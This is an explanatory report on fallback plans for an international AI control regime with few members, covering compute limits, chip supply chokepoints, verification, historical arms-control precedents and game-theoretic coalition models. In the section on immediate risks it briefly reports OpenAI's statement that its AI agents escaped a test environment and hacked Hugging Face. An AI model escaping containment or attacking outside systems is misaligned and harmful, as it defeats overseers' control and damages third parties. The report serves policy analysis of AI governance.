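# Fallback options if international cooperation on AI attracts few members or fails

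## What a control regime needs and how participation can fail

A control regime for AI is an international agreement that limits or supervises the development of advanced AI and gives its members ways to check and enforce compliance. Researchers have proposed several, and most proposals assume that the leading AI states, especially the United States and China, will sign. Fallback options are plans for what to do if they don't. No full regime was in force by late 2026. Diplomacy had produced non-binding appeals and some limited deals between the United States and China.

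The states that join a regime, or act together in place of one, form a coalition. A state that could join but stays outside is a holdout, whether it is hostile or reluctant. The regime tries to control frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

### Why governments might want limits

Much of the case for limits starts from the danger of a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a US–China race toward superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks) could go wrong in three ways. A rival could build it first. The race could start a war, because military AI gives leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge its chances. Or people could lose control of the AI,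 in which case it would matter little which country had built it.

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That figure reflects opinion, and the question assumed AI that outperforms people at every task. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who reply that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production, which would slow any sudden change.

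Governments also worry about more immediate risks. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Two months later, a group of national leaders warned of "serious risks to safety and security" from poorly managed frontier models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

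### The usual design

Most designs for a control regime intervene at training, because a frontier model is hard to make but easy to copy. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. There is also no reliable way to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. A regime that waited until a dangerous model existed would therefore have to police a great many small clusters.

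Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the most detailed version. MIRI, where Barnett also works, is a Berkeley organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their regime would limit compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The regime would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

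To enforce a ceiling, members have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored data centre. Members would track new chips from the factory and look for older ones using supply records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

A control regime also needs verification, the methods by which one party checks that another keeps the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts these into mechanisms on the chip, mechanisms outside it and methods that rely on personnel. The on-chip mechanisms cannot yet withstand attack by a state, so Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access. Barnett notes that if states trusted none of the tools, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's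 inspectors confirm it, though they would lose all the income from those chips. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similarly intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, even though they were adversaries.

Penalties rise in steps. Scher and colleagues start with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and end with action to disrupt the offending project.

The design's weak point is that a fixed ceiling becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would therefore fall below the 10^22 monitoring threshold in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest. To address this, the design also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, a measure that Scher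 and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea.

### Who controls the chips

Tracking chips is feasible only because so few firms can make them. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes the main steps in making them.

| Stage | Main firms | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Design, through a separate manufacturing chain | Huawei | China |
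| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication and final assembly | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | United States |

ASML has no competitor in these machines, and TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

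The United States has already used these chokepoints through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making machines, software or services to named countries or buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls effectively closed that market. Huawei has kept producing AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

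As a result, AI compute is very unevenly distributed. Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world has less than a fifth. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which counts chips by owner instead of location, Chinese customers held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equal to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total compute, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By Barnett's figures for training, the median would be enough hardware for several frontier runs at once, if anyone could gather it in one place.

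A coalition that includes the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could keep most countries from acquiring frontier chips in large numbers, but the same controls slow China down without stopping it.

### Why a single holdout counts for so much

Holdouts may undermine an AI treaty more than a pollution treaty, under which members' cuts still do some good even if other countries keep emitting. Barnett starts from the premise that catastrophically dangerous AI developed in any jurisdiction threatens all the others. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in an essay on states outside such a treaty, concludes that one incautious project could cancel the sacrifices of every member. If they are right, a regime that covers nine-tenths of the world's compute is not enough.

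Members that slow down also risk being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a similar figure of around seven months for the American lead. Automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, makes such short leads more worrying because whoever has it first might pull away quickly.

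Holdouts burden the coalition even when they have no dangerous project. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that members must spend resources monitoring them, and that a few researchers who move to a holdout can take scarce expertise with them. A member could also hide forbidden work on a holdout's territory. Firms in holdout countries avoid compliance costs and can undercut firms in the coalition, which then have a reason to lobby against the treaty.

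The value of partial membership depends on the threat. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that global coordination is unrealistic given current mistrust, but that cooperation among a willing few is still useful because each learns how the others would respond. That knowledge would help in a crisis but would do little about an uncontrollable superintelligence built elsewhere. For that threat, the MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on restricting chips. It argues that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could cut off the supply to outsiders, and that the chips outsiders already own would wear out or become obsolete.

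### Four ways participation can fail

States stay out of agreements for different reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show why those reasons matter. In the model, a leading state and a trailing state each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends largely on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the value of a safe victory. If both think it bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If neither does, and the two are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome.

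Two situations between these extremes look alike from outside. In "Trust", both states would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races on in the hope of overtaking it. Inspections can ease the fear, but they give a follower that wants to win no reason to pause. The leader needs some way to deny such a state the means to win or to penalize the attempt heavily enough to deter it. The model has only two players and treats a pause as all or nothing, so it cannot describe a coalition that grows state by state. It does distinguish reluctance from hostility, which discussions of "holdouts" often conflate.

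One of the four ways participation can fail in practice is slow accession, in which states that might well join do so late or one at a time. A small country may hesitate because its share of the monitoring would be expensive relative to its economy. Such a country needs money and technical help rather than threats, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that richer members provide that support. An agreement can also set an activation threshold, a minimum membership it must reach before its obligations take effect, so that the first states to sign don't have to restrain themselves alone.

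The absence of a major AI power is a separate problem that adding small members does not solve. The September 2026 appeal was supported by 22 leaders and remained open to others, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. By Epoch AI's count, those two countries have received about 82% of recent AI compute, so a binding treaty among all the other states would not cover most of it. But the signatories did include the Netherlands, home of the chipmaking equipment company ASML, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) shows. A coalition that lacks a major AI power has to look for that sort of leverage over it or prepare for what it may build.

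Withdrawal and secret cheating happen after the regime has begun to work, when members have already given something up. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, although Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The treaty therefore has to include exit terms from the start. Finke bases one of these, a notice period, on how long an outsider would need to build a data centre after acquiring enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest such project to date took around four months, so four months' notice would let a member leave in time to stay ahead, provided construction does not get faster. Exit clauses don't address members that stay and cheat, so the regime also needs inspectors and whistleblowers to detect them.

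There may also be no agreement at all. If the United States and China were at war, for example, Barnett expects that even basic diplomacy would become infeasible and each side would feel more pressure to build stronger AI. Without an agreement, accession terms and exit clauses are irrelevant, but a government can still act alone or with allies. For instance, it can keep an accurate register of the chips on its soil for later negotiators to use.

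### The families of fallback

The plans for these cases fall into seven groups. A coalition can combine them, but some undermine others. For example, export controls may protect a lead, but they also give the rival a reason to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot monitor.

- Enlarge the coalition, by rewarding states that join and raising the cost of staying out.
- Deny outsiders the inputs they would need, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them.
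- Deter a dangerous project with the threat of sanctions, sabotage or, at the extreme, armed force.
- Keep a lead, meaning the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capability, and use some of that time to make AI safer.
- Protect the coalition's own members from attack, coercion and accidents while others race.
- Keep later restraint possible, by tracking chips now and preventing chip production from spreading to states unlikely to accept inspection.
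- Settle for limited deals, such as an exchange of information about data centres and AI capabilities, where a full treaty is out of reach.

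## How earlier treaties dealt with states that stayed out, 1946–2026

Governments have tried several of these fallbacks for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The record begins in 1946, when the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control and the Soviet Union declined.

### The Baruch Plan and the race that followed

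In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made chief negotiator, told a new United Nations commission that the United States would give them up if the world accepted a control system. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Atomic Archive's full text of the speech, sets out the proposal. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch expected this to simplify inspection, because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant and any other such plant would be an unmistakable warning.

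Most of the scheme came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a board of consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drafted that spring. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid implying distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added it. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to block it. He argued there would be no time for debate, since a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

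Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning the bomb first and then discussing how to enforce the ban. He also refused any change to the veto. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the American plan a device for keeping the US monopoly. Moscow later made a small concession. In November 1946 Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection, though within the Security Council system, according to cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. It is doubtful that he wanted a deal. He had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up.

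The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think a better offer would not have worked, or at least that there were more than enough causes for the failure. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the US government had itself given up hope by mid-1946. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

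*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers in this field mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for instance, conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals won't regard similar AI proposals as fair either. The order of the plan's steps supports their reading, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still held bombs.

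The American fallback, in effect, was to keep building. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By 1967 the United States alone had about 31,000 warheads. Limits came slowly, starting in 1957 with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body than the one Baruch wanted. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. France and China stayed out of the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but their tests did not threaten the American and Soviet arsenals enough for either superpower to leave the treaty.

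The world got through those two decades without a nuclear war, but Finke cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in one.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its holdouts

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them. The other members renounced them and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this became possible only once the superpowers could each destroy the other and shared an interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states.

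The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm this. Members may sell nuclear materials and equipment to states outside the treaty only if the International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor what they sell. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common rules. In 1992 the group tightened those rules and began to require that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

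By then Pakistan had its own enrichment plant. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist, had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Supplier controls made a bomb more expensive and slowed the buyers, but they were less effective at stopping people from taking technical knowledge out of a facility.

Nuclear export restrictions weakened when a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty became valuable to members. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India could then buy civilian reactors and fuel, which gave it much of the benefit of membership without joining the treaty. A coalition that tries to isolate a large economy over AI should expect similar pressure from its exporters.

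North Korea is the only member to have used the exit clause. It gave notice in 1993 but, Finke notes, reversed the decision before the notice period ended. Under a 1994 deal, it froze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea withdrew in January 2003, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and tested its first weapon in 2006.

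The Security Council then imposed sanctions and tightened them after later tests, eventually banning North Korea's exports of coal and textiles and capping its oil imports. North Korea had tested six nuclear devices by 2017 and has kept its arsenal. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions may have discouraged other members from leaving, but no one can tell from a single case how much they mattered compared with those members' lack of interest in a bomb.

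Threats from outsiders can also end a deal between the largest powers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002. President Bush said the treaty prevented the government from protecting Americans against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states, none of which had signed it, and he also cited changes since the Soviet collapse. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be vulnerable in the same way if a third country began to catch up.

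### Trade limits in the ozone and chemical treaties

The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, planned from the start for states that might not join. Factories making these chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators and spray cans, could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The protocol therefore took effect only once at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

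The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them either. Members were later also barred from importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member that proved it was meeting the treaty's limits could keep trading. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and after 1990 a fund paid the cost of converting their factories.

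China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified, so the trade ban eventually had no states left to apply to. According to Finke, no state has withdrawn.

Scholars disagree about how much credit the trade ban deserves. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives it a great deal. He argues that once most large markets had joined, a country that stayed out would lose its customers, and that this threat was credible because members lost little by enforcing the ban. Murdoch and Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), are more sceptical. They found that many countries had cut CFC emissions before the protocol required it, which suggests that richer states would have made some of the cuts anyway. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes to sell in place of CFCs.

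The two accounts fit different groups of countries. The voluntary-cuts account fits the rich countries that joined early. It is hard to say whether the trade ban or the conversion fund persuaded the developing countries that joined later, because the two measures were introduced within about three years of each other.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three groups by how dangerous they are. Members may not transfer the most dangerous group to non-members. Since 2000 they have also been barred from transferring the second group, which includes some chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. They may transfer the third group only if the non-member buyer certifies that it won't use the chemicals to make weapons.

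The trade rule put pressure on a reluctant US government through American companies. The chemical industry told the Senate that staying out of the convention could cost the industry as much as $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. The rule gave firms in a potential holdout a reason to lobby for joining, whereas competition from holdouts may lead a coalition's firms to lobby against an AI treaty.

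Trade pressure had much less effect on governments that wanted the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members; Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had brought it close to American air strikes. It handed over the stocks it declared, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018.

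### Force against nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under IAEA inspection. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it ended the programme.

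Kreps and Fuhrmann compared this case with others in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), which covers attacks on nuclear facilities from the Second World War to 2007. They also found mixed results, with some attacks delaying programmes and others having little effect. Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor under construction in Syria is among the better cases for force, because Syria did not rebuild it. Syria had only one such reactor and depended on foreign help, so it had little it could continue in secret. Because governments choose which programmes to attack, it is difficult to know what would have happened without a strike.

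Iran had a much larger and more dispersed programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports officials' accounts of the effect. Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could build a weapon in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year, so by their estimates the attack added roughly six months.

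Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026, and this time the fighting became a long war. After two months, the estimate had not changed. The United States had mostly hit conventional forces, and some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily and safely destroy. The uranium mattered most. Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but cannot confirm this.

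Inspectors have not seen the enrichment sites since June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium. The nine-to-twelve-month estimate is therefore based on much poorer information than the earlier one.

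Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in late November that Iran had built its underground sites because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Eslami was defending Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, so his account is not neutral, but it fits what happened in Iraq. It also suggests that the threat of attack can push a programme underground even before an attack happens.

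The strikes have not produced a settlement either. In July, US analysts judged that continued attacks were unlikely to soften Iran's position (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026). In September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). By early December, the United States was blockading Iran's ports and President Trump said he no longer sought a deal (CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*).

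Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty for now. On 12 November its Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged the authorities to discuss leaving. The foreign ministry replied that Iran had not decided to leave and still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. If Iran leaves, the attacks will have helped turn a member under inspection into a state outside the treaty.

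### A member that cheated

Inspectors in Iran knew what they could no longer monitor, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union had helped write the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official records. At about the time it joined, it began greatly expanding its secret bioweapons programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines, did much of the new work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe an enterprise employing tens of thousands of people in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

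In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The clearest evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a former director of a Biopreparat institute who defected to Britain in 1989, and from the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who admitted the violation in 1992. By then the programme had run for about 17 years under a treaty that forbade it. In 2025, Finke notes, the United States was still accusing Russia of violating the convention.

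None of the penalties for states that stayed out could affect this programme, because the Soviet Union was a member in good standing and its laboratories bought equipment that any vaccine maker might need.

### How well the precedents fit AI

The case for supplier controls depends on whether AI chips resemble enriched uranium. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the chips don't. They point to large-scale chip smuggling into China and expect Chinese firms to catch up with the few companies that now dominate production. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker hardware. In their view, export controls can delay a technology's spread but cannot stop it.

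This is right about the limits of chip controls but oversimplifies the nuclear comparison. Natural uranium is fairly common. Enrichment capacity is scarce because the machines are hard to build, though Khan showed that their designs can leak. Chipmaking is, if anything, more concentrated, and China still has far less compute than the United States despite the smuggling. The chokepoint for training frontier models is therefore real, although it will weaken. It matters much less once a model exists, because a state can copy a model, unlike a reactor, which it has to build.

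AI's commercial value makes it harder to win support for a new Baruch Plan. In 1946 the nuclear industry barely existed, and governments controlled what there was. Private companies lead AI, and economies already depend on it. Zaidi and Dafoe point to two more differences. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the danger of an AI accident is harder to picture. And additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, so the superpowers could eventually stop adding to their arsenals without becoming less secure. AI has no obvious point at which further advances add much less value. If this is right, the leading states may never decide they have enough, whereas having enough nuclear weapons helped make the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

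AI's commercial value makes trade penalties stronger in one way and weaker in another. Losing a market that includes the United States and its allies would be far more costly than losing a market for refrigerators. But CFCs had substitutes, and a country that gives up frontier AI may have nothing comparable to switch to. Customs officers would also struggle to identify a program or a drug designed with forbidden AI. The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same problem when they considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, and decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. A coalition could much more easily enforce a ban on chips or on access to its data centres.

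Past strikes on nuclear sites are a poor guide to AI in one respect, because bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of its models stored elsewhere. They are more useful for predicting what happens afterwards. Iraq's scientists survived the raid on Osirak, and a rival's AI researchers would also survive. Anyone who proposes threatening AI projects with sabotage has to account for that, and for the loss of information that followed the strikes on Iran.

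The Soviet bioweapons case is a closer precedent for cheating through secret research on algorithms than through secret training runs. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to find than a germ laboratory. But a few dozen people could do research on algorithms inside an ordinary software company, and inspectors might have to rely on a defector to find it, as they did with Biopreparat.

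MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) objects to the non-proliferation model because it lets the leading powers keep what they deny to others. MIRI would bind those powers too, and prefers to compare its approach to wartime alliances. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia, and China's Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not yet so clear a threat, and that such coalitions last only as long as the danger does. The Soviet Union and the United States were allies against Germany until May 1945, 13 months before Baruch presented his plan.

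## Economic models of small coalitions, 1994–2015

In the early 1990s, while governments were negotiating over the ozone layer and the climate, economists began to model why states join treaties. A state can free ride by staying out and still enjoying the cleaner air that members pay for. An AI regime would have the same problem if one country's restraint made every other country safer.

### Treaties that no court can enforce

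States, unlike firms, can't rely on a court to enforce their agreements. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett (1995) points out that an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear or to accept a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it lasts only while its members find it worth keeping.

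Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, turned this idea into a model. Each state decides for itself whether to join. The members then choose whatever level of restraint is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Membership is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member would gain by leaving.
- No outsider would gain by joining.

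Whether a member gains by leaving depends on how the remaining members would react. In Barrett's model, they choose again what is best for their smaller group, which usually means doing less. This is the only punishment a deserter faces. It is credible because it serves the remaining members' own interests, but it is often mild.

### Ten identical states

Suppose ten identical states could each agree to hold back AI development. Each member loses 3.5 by holding back, but its restraint gives every state, including the member, a benefit of 1. If all ten joined, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A state that held back alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so no state would do it.

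Four members are the smallest group that gains, at 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 each. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left loses its own gain of 0.5. No member therefore wants to leave. No outsider wants to join either, because it already gets 4 without contributing and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. In a group of five, any member could raise its gain from 1.5 to 4 by leaving, because the other four would still gain by continuing.

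The ten states together gain 26 this way, out of a possible 65, and the six outsiders receive 24 of that 26. Changing how much states give up by restraining themselves shows why stable coalitions tend to be small when cooperation would achieve the most.

| Cost of restraint to each member | Stable membership | Each state's gain if all ten joined | Share of the possible total achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
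| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 90% |

When states give up little by restraining themselves, the world has a lot to gain from restraint, but two states are enough to make it worthwhile, so a third can stay out and still benefit. When they must give up a lot, a treaty needs nearly every state. Members stay because the treaty would collapse if one left, but even a complete treaty would achieve little.

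Barrett's own ten-country example lets countries choose how much pollution to cut. Each country's payoff is wQ − cq²/2, where q is its own cut, Q is the total of all cuts, and w and c set the benefits and costs. A country acting alone cuts w/c. In a coalition of m countries, each member cuts m times as much because it counts the benefit to all members. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, countries earn 3,800 each without a treaty. If three join, members earn 4,600 each and outsiders earn 6,200. A fourth country would earn only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The three-member treaty achieves about 12% of the total gain from full cooperation. Under this payoff formula, the stable coalition has three members however many countries there are.

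Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries join. But Barrett found that when many countries are involved, most sign only if full cooperation would add very little.

Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when states deal with each other year after year, a threat to end cooperation if anyone cheats works in theory only if they cannot renegotiate. In practice, after one country defects, the others would rather repair the treaty than carry out a threat that hurts themselves, and the defector knows this. With three or more countries, full cooperation may then be impossible to sustain. A treaty can still attract every state by asking very little of each, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that it works.

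### Penalties and tipping points

The ozone treaty's trade ban worked differently, because it threatened states with the loss of trade rather than the loss of the ozone layer. Suppose each member of the ten-state treaty imposes a penalty of 0.5 on every outsider and, for now, loses nothing by doing so. An outsider facing four members gets 4 in benefits and loses 2 in penalties. That leaves it with 2, more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. With five members, it is indifferent. With six, it joins, and so do all the others, because each new member increases the total penalty on those still outside.

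| Members an outsider faces | Its payoff if it stays out | If it joins and penalties are free to impose | If it joins and each penalty costs the sender 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 |

The treaty now has two stable sizes, four and ten, with a tipping point between them. If it reaches ten, there are no non-members left to penalise. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, reached the same result in a model of trade. A credible threat of sanctions could secure full cooperation without members actually restricting trade, provided the treaty also required a minimum number of participants.

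That minimum is the activation threshold. Many treaties have one, and Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why states that would like to free ride accept it. In the ten-state example, one possible reason is that early signatories risk nothing if the treaty takes effect only when six states have ratified, and once it is in force the penalties bring in the rest. A threshold of four would start the treaty sooner but could leave it stuck at four members, and a threshold of ten would give every state a veto.

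Imposing penalties usually costs something, if only because the target retaliates. If each penalty also costs the sender 0.5, an outsider is indifferent between joining and staying out when there are seven members, and joins when there are eight. Six members facing four holdouts would each spend 2 of their 2.5 gain on imposing penalties, so they would do better to drop them unless they expected the holdouts to yield soon. A penalty of only 0.25 would never work, because even the last holdout, facing nine members, would get 6.75 by staying out and 6.5 by joining.

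Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, derive a general formula for the case with retaliation. With N states, the number of members at which an outsider becomes indifferent is

(N − 1)/2 + F/(2T),

where F is what a state saves by free riding and T is what it loses in a trade war with one partner. In the example F is 2.5 and T is 0.5, which gives 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. The result is always more than half of the other states. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join will therefore find it safer to stay out, even if all of them would be better off inside.

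Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. In the harder version of the game, the tipping point was four players. When a single player could trigger the penalties, all 20 groups tried them, but fewer than half achieved full cooperation. When four players had to vote for the penalties first, and everyone who voted for them then had to cooperate, only three-quarters of the groups used them, but those groups succeeded. Groups that started without enough support rarely recovered. Students playing for about 20 euros are in a very different position from governments, but the experiment supports waiting for a threshold, at least where a delay does little harm.

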